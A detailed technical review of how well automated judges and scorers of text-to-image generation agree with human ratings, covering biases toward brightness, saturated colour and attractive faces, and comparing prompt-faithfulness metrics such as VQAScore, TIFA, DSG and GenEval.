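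Composition, which covers the number and position of things, is also part of following the prompt, and it did track the overall rating, so we can't conclude that people don't care about faithfulness. Many PartiPrompts are simple, such as "a tiger standing by some flowers", and if both images contain a tiger and flowers, objects can't decide the pair. That can't fully explain the result for objects, however. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on objects (0.501) than on any other quality, so raters must have seen a fair number of differences.

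*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) argues instead that people's preferences are closely tied to how well an image matches the prompt. In its four example pairs, the preferred image is also the more faithful one. In one pair the preferred image has two portals and the other has only one, and in another two androids hold hands instead of merely standing together. Parthasarathy and colleagues would probably count both differences as composition, so these examples conflict with their results less than they first seem to. But four selected pairs are weak evidence of how often faithfulness determines which image people prefer, and the quantitative evidence compares the match to the prompt with the outputs of preference scorers, not with new human choices.

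Random error is another, simpler explanation for GPT-4o's unrelated ratings. Its ratings had a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.50 with people's on each of the six qualities. If its ratings were human ratings with independent noise added, so that each had a correlation of 0.4 with the human version, two qualities that correlate at 0.6 in the human ratings would correlate at only 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10 in GPT-4o's. A noisy copy of a human rater would therefore show much the same pattern. Asking GPT-4o each question several times and averaging the answers would show how much of the pattern is noise.

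The procedure also differed between people and judges. People gave all seven ratings on one screen, so someone who already liked an image may have favoured it on the other questions too (a halo effect). GPT-4o answered each question in a separate request, without seeing its earlier answers. This difference would make the human ratings more closely related to one another than GPT-4o's, even if both saw the images in the same way.

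Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings are better evidence of a real difference. It also answered in separate requests, and it agreed with people slightly less than GPT-4o did on most qualities, yet its overall and objects ratings were strongly correlated, more so than in the human ratings. Noise and separate requests weaken correlations, so they can't explain this stronger one. But the correlation doesn't prove that the requested objects caused Claude's overall ratings. Proving that would take an experiment that changes one quality of an image and leaves the rest alone, as some studies of brightness do.

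### Testing one quality at a time

Parthasarathy and colleagues also built large sets of artificial images in which they controlled a single quality. They showed the judge one image at a time. It answered yes or no in three of the tests, where guessing would score about 50%, and rated aesthetics from 1 to 10.

| Test | Person | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Best fine-tuned LLaVA |
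|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 47.8% | 57.6% |
| Left, right, above, below | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 81.8% |
| Aesthetics (Pearson) | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.847 |

**Anatomy.** The images show a 3D human body model, rendered with ordinary graphics software, whose joints bend normally in half the images and abnormally in the rest. No prompted judge did clearly better than guessing at telling the two apart. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute this mainly to judges calling energetic but possible poses impossible, such as a person kicking a football or a runner seen from below. This resembles the preference for familiar images that Roy and colleagues found in other judges.

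Next they had the judges estimate the joint angles before answering. The estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed at 46% for GPT and Gemini and 54% for Claude, so the judges could describe a pose without being able to tell whether a body could hold it. The paper attributes this to image encoders such as CLIP learning from captions, which teach a model to recognise objects much more than to reason about space. This is plausible, since captions rarely mention the angle of an elbow, but the experiment doesn't test it.

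GPT-4o's anatomy ratings on the real pairs had a correlation of 0.398 with people's, so the result doesn't show that it misses all bad anatomy in generated images. The anatomy question for those pairs also covered misshapen objects and missing parts, which are often easier to spot than a joint that bends slightly too far. The person's score of 78.2% suggests that some of the artificial bodies are hard to classify from a single viewpoint.

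**Position.** Each image shows two household objects, one above, below, to the left or to the right of the other, and the judge has to classify whether the arrangement matches the prompt. GPT-4o was right about three quarters of the time, well above chance but poor for a task people find trivial. Fine-tuning LLaVA on similar images raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 91.2%, so much of the problem seems to be a lack of suitable training examples.

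**Style.** The six styles are anime, art, Disney, Midjourney, realism and scenery. They overlap because a Midjourney image can be realistic and a realistic image can show scenery. This probably explains why the person scored only 79% and why a model trained on the same labels scored slightly higher. The 17-point gap between the person and GPT-4o may partly reflect unfamiliarity with these categories.

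**Aesthetics.** The correct answers in this test are ratings by AesExpert, another multimodal model, so LLaVA's score of 0.847 shows that it learned to imitate AesExpert, not that it judges aesthetics better than the person who scored 0.671. Agreement with AesExpert is also a poor guide to agreement with people. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.586 here, slightly above GPT-4o, but on the real pairs its aesthetics ratings correlated at only 0.211 with people's, compared with 0.376 for GPT-4o. Claude did poorly here but nearly as well as GPT-4o on the real pairs. The change from comparing two images to rating one may explain some of these differences.

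The fine-tuned results are the best of several dozen training runs, so they overstate how well a typical run did. The run that scored 57.6% on anatomy was not even trained on the anatomy images. Training LLaVA on the artificial tasks, such as telling left from right, did not help it judge the real pairs, where the fine-tuned models' overall ratings had close to zero correlation with people's.

### Newer judges

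All five prompted judges in the work of Parthasarathy and colleagues were more than a year old when AAAI, an AI conference, published it in March 2026. Several later studies repeat parts of the design, but none has both people and current judges rate the same images on separate qualities and overall.

The closest study is *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026). Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each image on four qualities, with Gemini using instructions modelled on VIEScore. The images came from 14 generators and included edited pictures. The table compares one person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, and Gemini's ratings with the average of two people's. The last column shows how far Gemini's ratings were above or below people's on a scale from 0 to 1.

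| Quality | Spearman, one person | Spearman, Gemini | Gemini minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetics | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

Gemini agreed with the raters more closely than another person did on everything except artifacts, which here include extra limbs and garbled text. It did much better than the 2024 judges, although part of its agreement comes from telling strong generators from weak ones. On text-to-image pictures by GPT-Image-1, the best generator, Gemini's correlation with people was only 0.39.

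Gemini judged how well images matched the prompt too strictly and flaws too leniently, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the overall score (last column). The study calculated that score by averaging the four qualities. Nobody gave a separate overall rating, so we can't tell from the results which quality matters most to people or to Gemini.

*TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme leniency about flaws. People rated whether images from five recent generators were physically plausible, including anatomy and the structure of objects. When asked for a plain rating from 1 to 5, GPT-5.5 rated almost every image highly, and the correlation with people's ratings was near zero. For three of the generators, it gave every image in one of the two prompt sets the same rating. Asking it separately about 18 kinds of error raised the Spearman correlation to about 0.43. So GPT-5.5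 can detect some of these errors, but they have almost no effect on its rating unless the instructions mention them. If it gives overall verdicts in the same way, anatomy will count for much less in them than it did for Parthasarathy and colleagues' raters.

Newer judges may also distinguish less between the separate qualities than GPT-4o seemed to. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took side-by-side figures from computer vision papers and asked judges which output was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The correct answer was the output that the source paper's authors had claimed was best. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.6%, compared with 32.2% for guessing. When the criterion was replaced with "Which output is better overall?", the six judges tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-codex, kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

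Vu and colleagues conclude that the judges hardly use the criterion. But the correct answer is always the authors' own method or a variant of it, which may well be the best output in most respects. Even a judge that followed every criterion perfectly could therefore keep most of its accuracy on the overall question. A better test would use pairs in which one image wins on the criterion and the other wins overall. The outputs also include depth maps and 3D shapes, so the result may not apply to text-to-image generation.

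Among studies of recent models, *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) comes closest to the original finding. It reports that frontier multimodal models rank faces by attractiveness about as well as an individual human rater, or better. Both people and models rated older faces lower, but only people rated male faces lower.

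## Brightness, polish and style: when looks change the score

An experimenter can test whether looks affect a judge's score by changing only an image's appearance, for example by brightening it, and asking the judge how well each version matches the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention brightness, the two scores should differ only by random error. To measure that error, the experimenter has to score the original image more than once.

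This design suits prompted judges, because a researcher can ask them about faithfulness alone. But a learned preference scorer may give the prettier version a higher score because it learned to predict overall preference. A stricter test for scorers uses a prompt for a dark, blurred or ugly picture. The less attractive image is then the faithful one, and probably also the one the prompt's writer wants.

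### The FRAME experiments

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) applied the first design to prompted judges. Its benchmark, FRAME, has 500 DALL·E 3 images, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. The researchers often altered a prompt before generating the image, so that the images would match the original prompts to varying degrees. For example, an image paired with a request for three flamingos in a meadow might have been generated from a prompt for four flamingos in a rainforest. Two of the researchers rated how well each image matched its original prompt, from 1 to 5.

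Nine prompted judges (eight in the first version of the paper, which lacked OpenAI's o3) then rated the images before and after various edits. Four of the edits change only the appearance:

- scaling the brightness;
- gamma correction, which shifts the mid-tones but leaves pure black and white alone;
- padding, which adds a black border;
- a beauty filter, used only on the images of people.

Hwang and colleagues also added text or marks to the images, which often raised scores more than these edits did.

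The table gives average ratings on the judges' scale of 0 to 5.

| Judge | Images | Unaltered | Brightness | Gamma | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | People | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | Animals | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Illustrations | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | Indoor | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o | Outdoor | 2.37 | 2.41 | 2.37 | 2.38 |
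| GPT-4.1 | People | 1.65 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | Animals | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Illustrations | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | Indoor | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | Outdoor | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.85 |

The beauty filter lowered GPT-4o's average for people by 8.3%, from 1.14 to 1.05, and barely changed GPT-4.1's (1.65 to 1.64).

### Is the inflation systematic?

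Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges consistently inflate the scores of manipulated images. They report the changes as percentages, which look large because the starting scores are low. Gamma correction raised GPT-4o's rating of indoor scenes by 15.4%, or only 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Brightness, gamma and padding each raised GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's ratings by 0.03 to 0.08 points when averaged over the five kinds of image.

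An edit counts as successful if it raises the average score at all, so an edit with no real effect would succeed about half the time. For GPT-4o, the edits, including text and marks, succeeded in 23 of 34 combinations of edit and image type (68%).

The way Hwang and colleagues chose the settings makes success by chance even more likely. For each judge and kind of image, they tried 16 strengths each of brightness and gamma and seven widths of padding, then reported the setting that raised the average score most. If brightness had no effect and the averages varied at random, the unaltered images would have the highest of the 17 averages in only one search out of 17, so about 94% of searches would end in a "success". For padding, the figure would be 7 in 8, or 88%. The actual shares across the nine judges were 87% for brightness (39 of 45), 87% for gamma and 84% for padding. Picking the best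 of several random results could therefore produce as many successes as they found.

Some of the selected "brightness" edits use a factor below 1, which darkens the image. The largest rise in points under this heading, from 3.73 to 4.09 for LLaVA-OneVision on illustrations, came from a factor of 0.9.

The beauty filter is a cleaner test because the paper lists no search over the filter's settings. Five of the nine judges gave the filtered images higher average scores and four gave them lower ones, about the split expected by chance.

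One part of the study does suggest that the edits themselves raise scores. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Hwang and colleagues kept the settings they had already found and changed the instructions, so they were no longer picking settings that happened to score well. When the instructions asked for reasoning before the score, brightness edits still raised the average score from 1.72 to 1.82, and padding raised it to 1.85. A general warning to ignore superficial changes didn't help, as brightness edits raised scores by 6.2%, compared with 5.9% under the standard instructions. Naming and defining the edit cut the rise to 0.8% for brightness, but only from 10.4% to 5.6% for padding.

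Even a real rise in scores might not be a bias in judging faithfulness. The human raters judged only the match to the prompt, while the judges' instructions mentioned "quality, coherence, and relevance". A judge that rates a clearer picture slightly higher may be following those instructions.

The human scale also starts at 1, while the judges' scale starts at 0, so the raw averages are not directly comparable. If the ends of the two scales mean the same thing, the human average of 2.57 corresponds to (2.57 − 1) / 4 × 5 ≈ 1.96 on the judges' scale. GPT-4.1's 1.81 is close to that, GPT-4o's 1.28 is too low, and LLaVA-OneVision's 3.86 is far too high. A small rise in GPT-4o's ratings therefore moves them closer to the human average, so it is misleading to call them "inflated". The rise would still be a bias if an irrelevant edit caused it.

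FRAME shows that someone who can try many edits will usually find one that slightly raises a judge's average score, but it doesn't show that prompted judges prefer bright or polished images in general.

### Saturated colours and attractive faces

The evidence for learned preference scorers is stronger. *Guidance Matters* (2026) looks at colour, starting from a common setting in image generators called the guidance scale. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

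prediction = without prompt + scale × (with prompt − without prompt)

A higher guidance scale makes the image follow the prompt more closely, but it can also oversaturate the colours and cause visible defects. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPS v2's score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.60 at a scale of 20, although the picture looked worse. Some of the rise could reflect a better match to the prompt, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of looks on the score.

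A second experiment changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2's score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward's. This is better evidence because the content stayed the same, but the sample is small. Part of the effect may be legitimate, since a greyed-out photo of a red bus matches the words "red bus" less well.

Not every scorer gives higher scores to strong colour. In *Guidance Matters*, scores from LAION's aesthetic predictor and PickScore did not follow the general upward trend over guidance scales from 5.5 to 20, although the paper elsewhere lists PickScore among the affected scorers. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which trained models to fill in missing parts of images, reports from inspecting sample images that PickScore gives higher scores to dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions.

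Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits with a model that strengthens or weakens one attribute at a time. They varied 40 attributes, such as "pale skin" and "attractive", at four random strengths each, which gave 16,000 images, all with the caption "a photo of a face". Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the scores of HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), another learned preference scorer. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, so preference training is a likely source of the correlation.

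Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the editing model may have changed more than attractiveness. They therefore also tested HPSv3 on two sets of real photographs with human attractiveness labels, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels on both sets. The correlation between score and attractiveness is often weaker in ordinary use. With full prompts and faces from five generators, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for the four most affected scorers, and it was 0.09 for HPSv3 on images from FLUX.2.

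These prompts don't ask for a plain face, so the scores could be defended as measures of overall preference. Mannering and colleagues also used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", for which that defence fails. They searched for starting noise that would make a generator's image score higher on HPS v2.1. After 20 steps, the average score of images from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and their average attractiveness, as predicted by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The scorer gave higher scores to images that contradicted the prompt. The attractiveness predictor is only 81% accurate on labelled photographs, but its errors are unlikely to explain so large a change.

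### When the prompt asks for an ugly image

Guo and colleagues tested such requests more broadly, using the pairs in which one image comes from an ordinary caption and the other from a rewrite that asks for flaws. They tested both the scorers and a prompted judge, GPT-5-Chat, on these pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the image that, according to a large Qwen3-VL model, better followed the rewritten prompt. That model's verdicts agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.80).

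| Judge | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | image-text matching | 96.5% |
| CLIP | image-text matching | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | prompted judge | 85.3% |
| PickScore | learned preference scorer | 85.1% |
| HPS v1 | learned preference scorer | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | learned preference scorer | 76.2% |
| MPS | learned preference scorer | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | learned preference scorer | 56.5% |
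| HPSv3 | learned preference scorer | 38.1% |

The table shows how often each judge chooses a deliberately flawed image when the prompt asks for one. It is a poor measure of general skill because, judging from CLIP's published results, the flawed image was the correct choice in roughly nine of ten pairs or more. HPSv3 usually chooses the ordinary image, while PickScore and GPT-5-Chat usually choose the flawed one. GPT-5-Chat's figure is slightly too low because Guo and colleagues counted its ties as votes for the ordinary image.

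In the table, ImageReward is 20 points less accurate than BLIP, and HPS v1 is 8 points less accurate than CLIP. Each scorer started from the model it is compared with here, and neither BLIP nor CLIP was trained on preferences. Both could match the flawed images to these prompts, so the drop is unlikely to come from a failure to understand the prompts. Preference training probably made the scorers give more weight to looks.

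Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with emotions. They generated pictures of happy people, then had an image editor change only the emotion to a negative one. Each judge had to choose between the two versions for a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Judge | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
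| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher in about four of five pairs when the prompt specified anger. This is stronger evidence than the flawed-image pairs provide, because the two images in those pairs were generated separately and can differ in many ways.

The same problem appears with photographs whose flaws are intentional. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 of them from a photography site, with effects such as motion blur, grain and extreme exposure. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing both the content and the effect, and the other describing only the content. A generator then made a clean image from the content-only caption. HPSv3, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 15, scored both images against the full caption and rated the clean image 5.90 points higher on average. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate damaged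 film.

Some of that gap may come from a bias in HPSv3 toward generated images over photographs. Comparing its scores for ordinary photographs and generated images of the same content would show how much.

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings. The average was 5.86, which would place tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. This comparison is weaker because the paintings and the leaderboard images have different prompts, and preference training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The low average could come from the captions as well as the style.

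The LAION aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so it can't take a requested style into account. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited it and found that it favours realistic images and western and Japanese art. Images with captions that mention women were also more likely to score at least 6.5 than those with captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

### Can scorers also mark down attractive images?

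Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue almost the opposite, that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to rich, attractive images. They approximate CLIP's score as

score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose a short prompt contains 4 units of information and an image shows exactly those 4. The image scores 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. Another image that shows the same 4 units plus 12 units of extra scenery and texture scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, even though it also shows everything the prompt asks for.

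To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand prompts from Pick-a-Pic and generated a detailed image from each expanded prompt. They compared each detailed image with the one Pick-a-Pic users had preferred for the original prompt. The aesthetic predictor ranked the detailed image higher in 77.8% of pairs, PickScore in 75.4%, HPS v2 in 71.6%, ImageReward in 58.0% and CLIP in 52.8%.

One of two BLIP matching scores fell just below half, at 48.4%. All three preference scorers favoured the detailed image more often than not, so these results don't support a general penalty for rich images. They suggest that preference training made PickScore and HPS v2 favour the detailed image much more often than CLIP, which chose it about half the time. Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed image was always better. That is often reasonable for overall preference, but someone who asks for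 a cat may not want a building behind it, and a judge of faithfulness has no reason to reward details that nobody requested.

### Is a taste for attractive images a bias?

One defence of the scorers is that people like attractive images too. People's overall ratings closely follow their ratings of aesthetics, and *Guidance Matters* cites research showing that people enjoy colourful pictures. A scorer that predicts human choices has to learn this preference, and removing it would make its predictions less accurate.

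Mannering and colleagues show how strong the human preference for attractive faces can be. They used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two teams, generated faces and real photographs. When the generated faces were much more attractive, the generated team led by about 124 Elo points, enough to win two matches in three. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive, the real team led by only about 12 points. The researchers chose the faces to create these contrasts, so the simulation doesn't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

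When a prompt leaves the look open and two images both show the requested face, a judge of overall preference can fairly predict that people will choose the more attractive one. But a judge of faithfulness should not favour a smiling face for the prompt "an angry man", even though most people prefer smiling faces. This is still an error when people rating fidelity make it too.

Scorers trained on overall preference may also differ because they learned from different people. In Guo and colleagues' results, PickScore and HPS v1 accepted the flawed image most often, apart from ties with other kinds of judge. Both learned from people choosing among images for their own prompts. ImageReward and HPS v2.1, which learned from paid annotators judging other people's prompts, accepted it less often, and HPSv3, which relied largely on paid annotators, accepted it least. A plausible explanation is that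 someone who has just asked for a blurred photo has a reason to choose the blurred one, while a stranger may just see a bad photo. This is unproven, because the scorers also differ in their prompts, instructions and backbones.

Guo and colleagues answer two further objections. The first is that the requested effects are technical flaws, not artistic choices. They reply that only low clarity might count as a technical flaw, but that photographers often use blur on purpose. The second is that a default that pleases most users is practical. They accept such a default but argue that an explicit request should override it. To show that a model can do both, they cite Google's image generator Nano Banana, which makes conventionally attractive images and also makes deliberately unattractive ones when asked.

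Mannering and colleagues similarly propose that a face's attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt mentions it. That rule is right for judging faithfulness but too strict for judging overall preference, since people may want a pleasant picture without saying so.

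## Prompt faithfulness: scorers and question-based metrics

A scorer that favours attractive images can still be useful if it detects when an image is missing something specified in the prompt. Researchers test this ability separately by asking people to rate only how well each image matches its prompt.

### What a prompt can ask for

The hardest prompts are compositional, meaning that it matters how the words combine as well as which words are there. Such a prompt can specify:

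- objects, the things that have to appear;
- attributes, such as colour or material, which have to belong to the right object ("a red cube and a blue sphere" rules out a blue cube);
- counts, such as "three cats";
- relations, which can be spatial ("under the table") or actions ("a dog chasing a cat");
- negation, where something has to be absent ("a bookshelf with no books").

An image with all the right objects can still fail on any of the other four.

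*GenAI-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which comes from the same team as VQAScore, uses 1,600 prompts written by graphic designers. About half are basic prompts that involve only objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The rest are advanced prompts that add counts, negation, comparisons ("the taller cup") or words such as "every". The benchmark includes 38,400 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, 28,800 of them for images from six generators and the rest for videos.

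DALL·E 3, the best of the six generators, averaged 4.3 on the basic prompts and 3.4 on the advanced ones. On negation it scored 3.0, barely ahead of the much weaker Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 2.9.

### VQAScore against the preference scorers

The table shows how often each metric ordered two images the same way as the human ratings, with ties counted by the method of Deutsch and colleagues. Each pair has three possible outcomes, including a tie, so chance level is not exactly 50%.

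| Metric | All prompts | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 49.6% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| ImageReward | 56.6% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 46.6% |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | 64.1% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| VQAScore (GPT-4o) | not given | 69.3% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

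VQAScore, which uses the probability of a "yes" answer to a single question about the whole prompt, leads in every column. The three preference scorers do worst on negation. The table omits DSG because its published figures for basic and advanced skills are the same except that two are swapped, which must be a copying error. DSG reached 54.6% over all prompts.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the preference scorers because it includes pairs of images made for different prompts, and preference scores are not comparable across prompts.

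Lin and colleagues also compared VQAScore with VIEScore and GPT4V-Eval, two judges that prompt GPT-4V for a written rating. On TIFA160, a set of 800 rated images, VQAScore ordered 71.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.3% for ImageReward, about 64% for each of the two GPT-4V judges, 59.4% for PickScore and 54.1% for CLIPScore. On 100 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, VQAScore agreed with people on 84%, VIEScore on 78% and GPT4V-Eval on 74%, but with so few pairs the margin of error is seven to nine points.

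These results don't show that GPT-4V was worse at reading images than the small CLIP-FlanT5, because the judges wrote coarse ratings, while VQAScore is a decimal number. When *GenAI-Bench* computed VQAScore with GPT-4o, accuracy rose by about five points or more on every skill in the table.

### Picking the best of three or nine images

Best-of-N selection is a fairer test for the preference scorers, since all the candidates share a prompt. For 800 of the prompts, the researchers generated nine images per prompt with each of two models, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, and had three people rate every image. The table shows how much the average human rating rose when each metric chose the image. Without selection, the average ratings were 4.03 for DALL·E 3 and 3.30 for Stable Diffusion XL.

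| Chosen by | DALL·E 3, best of 3 | DALL·E 3, best of 9 | SDXL, best of 3 | SDXL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| ImageReward | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| HPS v2 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| PickScore | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| DSG | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| VQAScore | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| Human ratings | +0.36 | +0.58 | +0.36 | +0.65 |

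*GenAI-Bench* describes VQAScore as two to three times as effective as other methods. That is about right for DALL·E 3, but on Stable Diffusion XL, VQAScore is 1.5 times as effective as PickScore with nine images and barely more effective with three.

VQAScore's lead also comes mostly from the advanced prompts. With nine DALL·E 3 images, VQAScore raised the rating by 0.28 and PickScore by 0.04 on those prompts. On basic prompts the gains were 0.11 and 0.09, so someone with simple prompts would gain little by switching to VQAScore.

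Choosing images by VQAScore achieved about 40% of the gain from choosing them by human ratings. The true share is probably higher, because the same human ratings were used both to choose the images and to grade them, so images rated too high by chance inflate the gain from human ratings.

In cases where VQAScore disagreed with people, it repeatedly miscounted large groups of objects, overlooked things that took up little of the image, and misread ambiguous wording, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

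### One question or several

TIFA and DSG split the prompt into several questions instead of asking one. A language model writes the questions, a second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Unlike a single VQAScore, the separate answers show the user which element is missing.

Splitting a prompt into questions can lose the connection between its parts. One Winoground caption describes a person talking angrily on the phone while another person sits happily. Lin and colleagues found that DSG turned this into questions such as "is the someone talking angrily?", which don't properly distinguish the two people. With CLIP-FlanT5 answering the questions, DSG passed the image part of Winoground 11.5% of the time and TIFA passed it 19.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% for VQAScore.

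Ties make that gap look larger than it is, because a tie fails the item. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran several of these metrics on Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model. VQAScore passed the image part 82.8% of the time, not far below the human 88.5%. DSG passed 46.5%, and a metric that averages the probabilities of "yes" to several questions passed 71.8%. Much of the older metrics' weakness therefore came from the models they ran on and from rounding each answer to right or wrong.

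### Twelve metrics on eight kinds of prompt

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 metrics with existing human ratings of 2,400 images. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench++, which sorts them into eight categories. The table gives Spearman correlations for seven of the metrics. DA Score is a question-based metric that checks whether each object has the right attributes.

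| Category | VQAScore | ImageReward | HPS | PickScore | TIFA | DSG | DA Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.219 | 0.263 | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.405 | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.270 | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.463 |
| Texture | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.601 | 0.516 | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.711 |
| 2D spatial relations | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.139 | 0.195 | 0.427 | 0.297 |
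| Non-spatial relations | 0.495 | 0.512 | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.453 |
| Counts | 0.473 | 0.484 | 0.471 | 0.337 | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.462 |
| Complex prompts | 0.638 | 0.424 | 0.270 | 0.167 | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.488 |

Kasaei and colleagues conclude that no metric is best in every category. If the images are evenly divided among the categories, each has about 300, and a single correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.1. Several of the leads are therefore too small to be reliable, including HPS's on non-spatial relations and ImageReward's on texture. VQAScore's leads on complex prompts and 2D relations are clearer, as is DA Score's on colour.

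VQAScore has the highest average correlation over the eight categories, at 0.53, but ImageReward is close behind at 0.51 and beats it in five of them. ImageReward does much better here than on GenAI-Bench. Aesthetic quality alone doesn't explain this result, since the LAION aesthetic predictor has correlations of only 0.04 to 0.20.

A more likely explanation is that the test suits ImageReward. The images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and four methods from the same period designed to make such generators follow prompts better, and ImageReward was trained on Stable Diffusion images. Most of the categories also test one thing at a time, and ImageReward performs much worse than VQAScore on the complex prompts, which combine several.

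PickScore, by contrast, does worse than plain CLIP in seven of the eight categories. On 3D relations, such as one object in front of another, its correlation is 0.139, compared with 0.315 for CLIP.

Kasaei and colleagues included no prompted judges, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o or Gemini would have done better on these images.

### Scores that bunch near 1

Kasaei and colleagues also found that scores from the question-based metrics, including VQAScore, often saturate near 1. This happens because many of the questions are easy. If a prompt asks for a dog on a sofa and two images both show one, the answering model may give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for each.

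The effect of saturation depends on how the metric combines its answers. With three yes-or-no questions, TIFA and DSG can give only four scores, and every image that passes all three gets exactly 1. VQAScore can still rank these images, but a difference between 0.993 and 0.989 could come from lighting as easily as from content. Saturation matters little when half the images are plainly wrong, but much more in best-of-N selection with a strong generator, where most candidates already contain everything the questions cover.

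### How GenEval fell behind

A metric can also become less useful as generators improve. GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts such as "a photo of two backpacks". An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, detects the objects, and CLIP identifies their colours. When GenEval came out, this procedure matched human judgments on 83% of images.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 new human judgments of images from eight generators. The first two columns of figures below come from that paper, and the third is a calculation explained after the table.

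| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Score expected from a constant 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78 |

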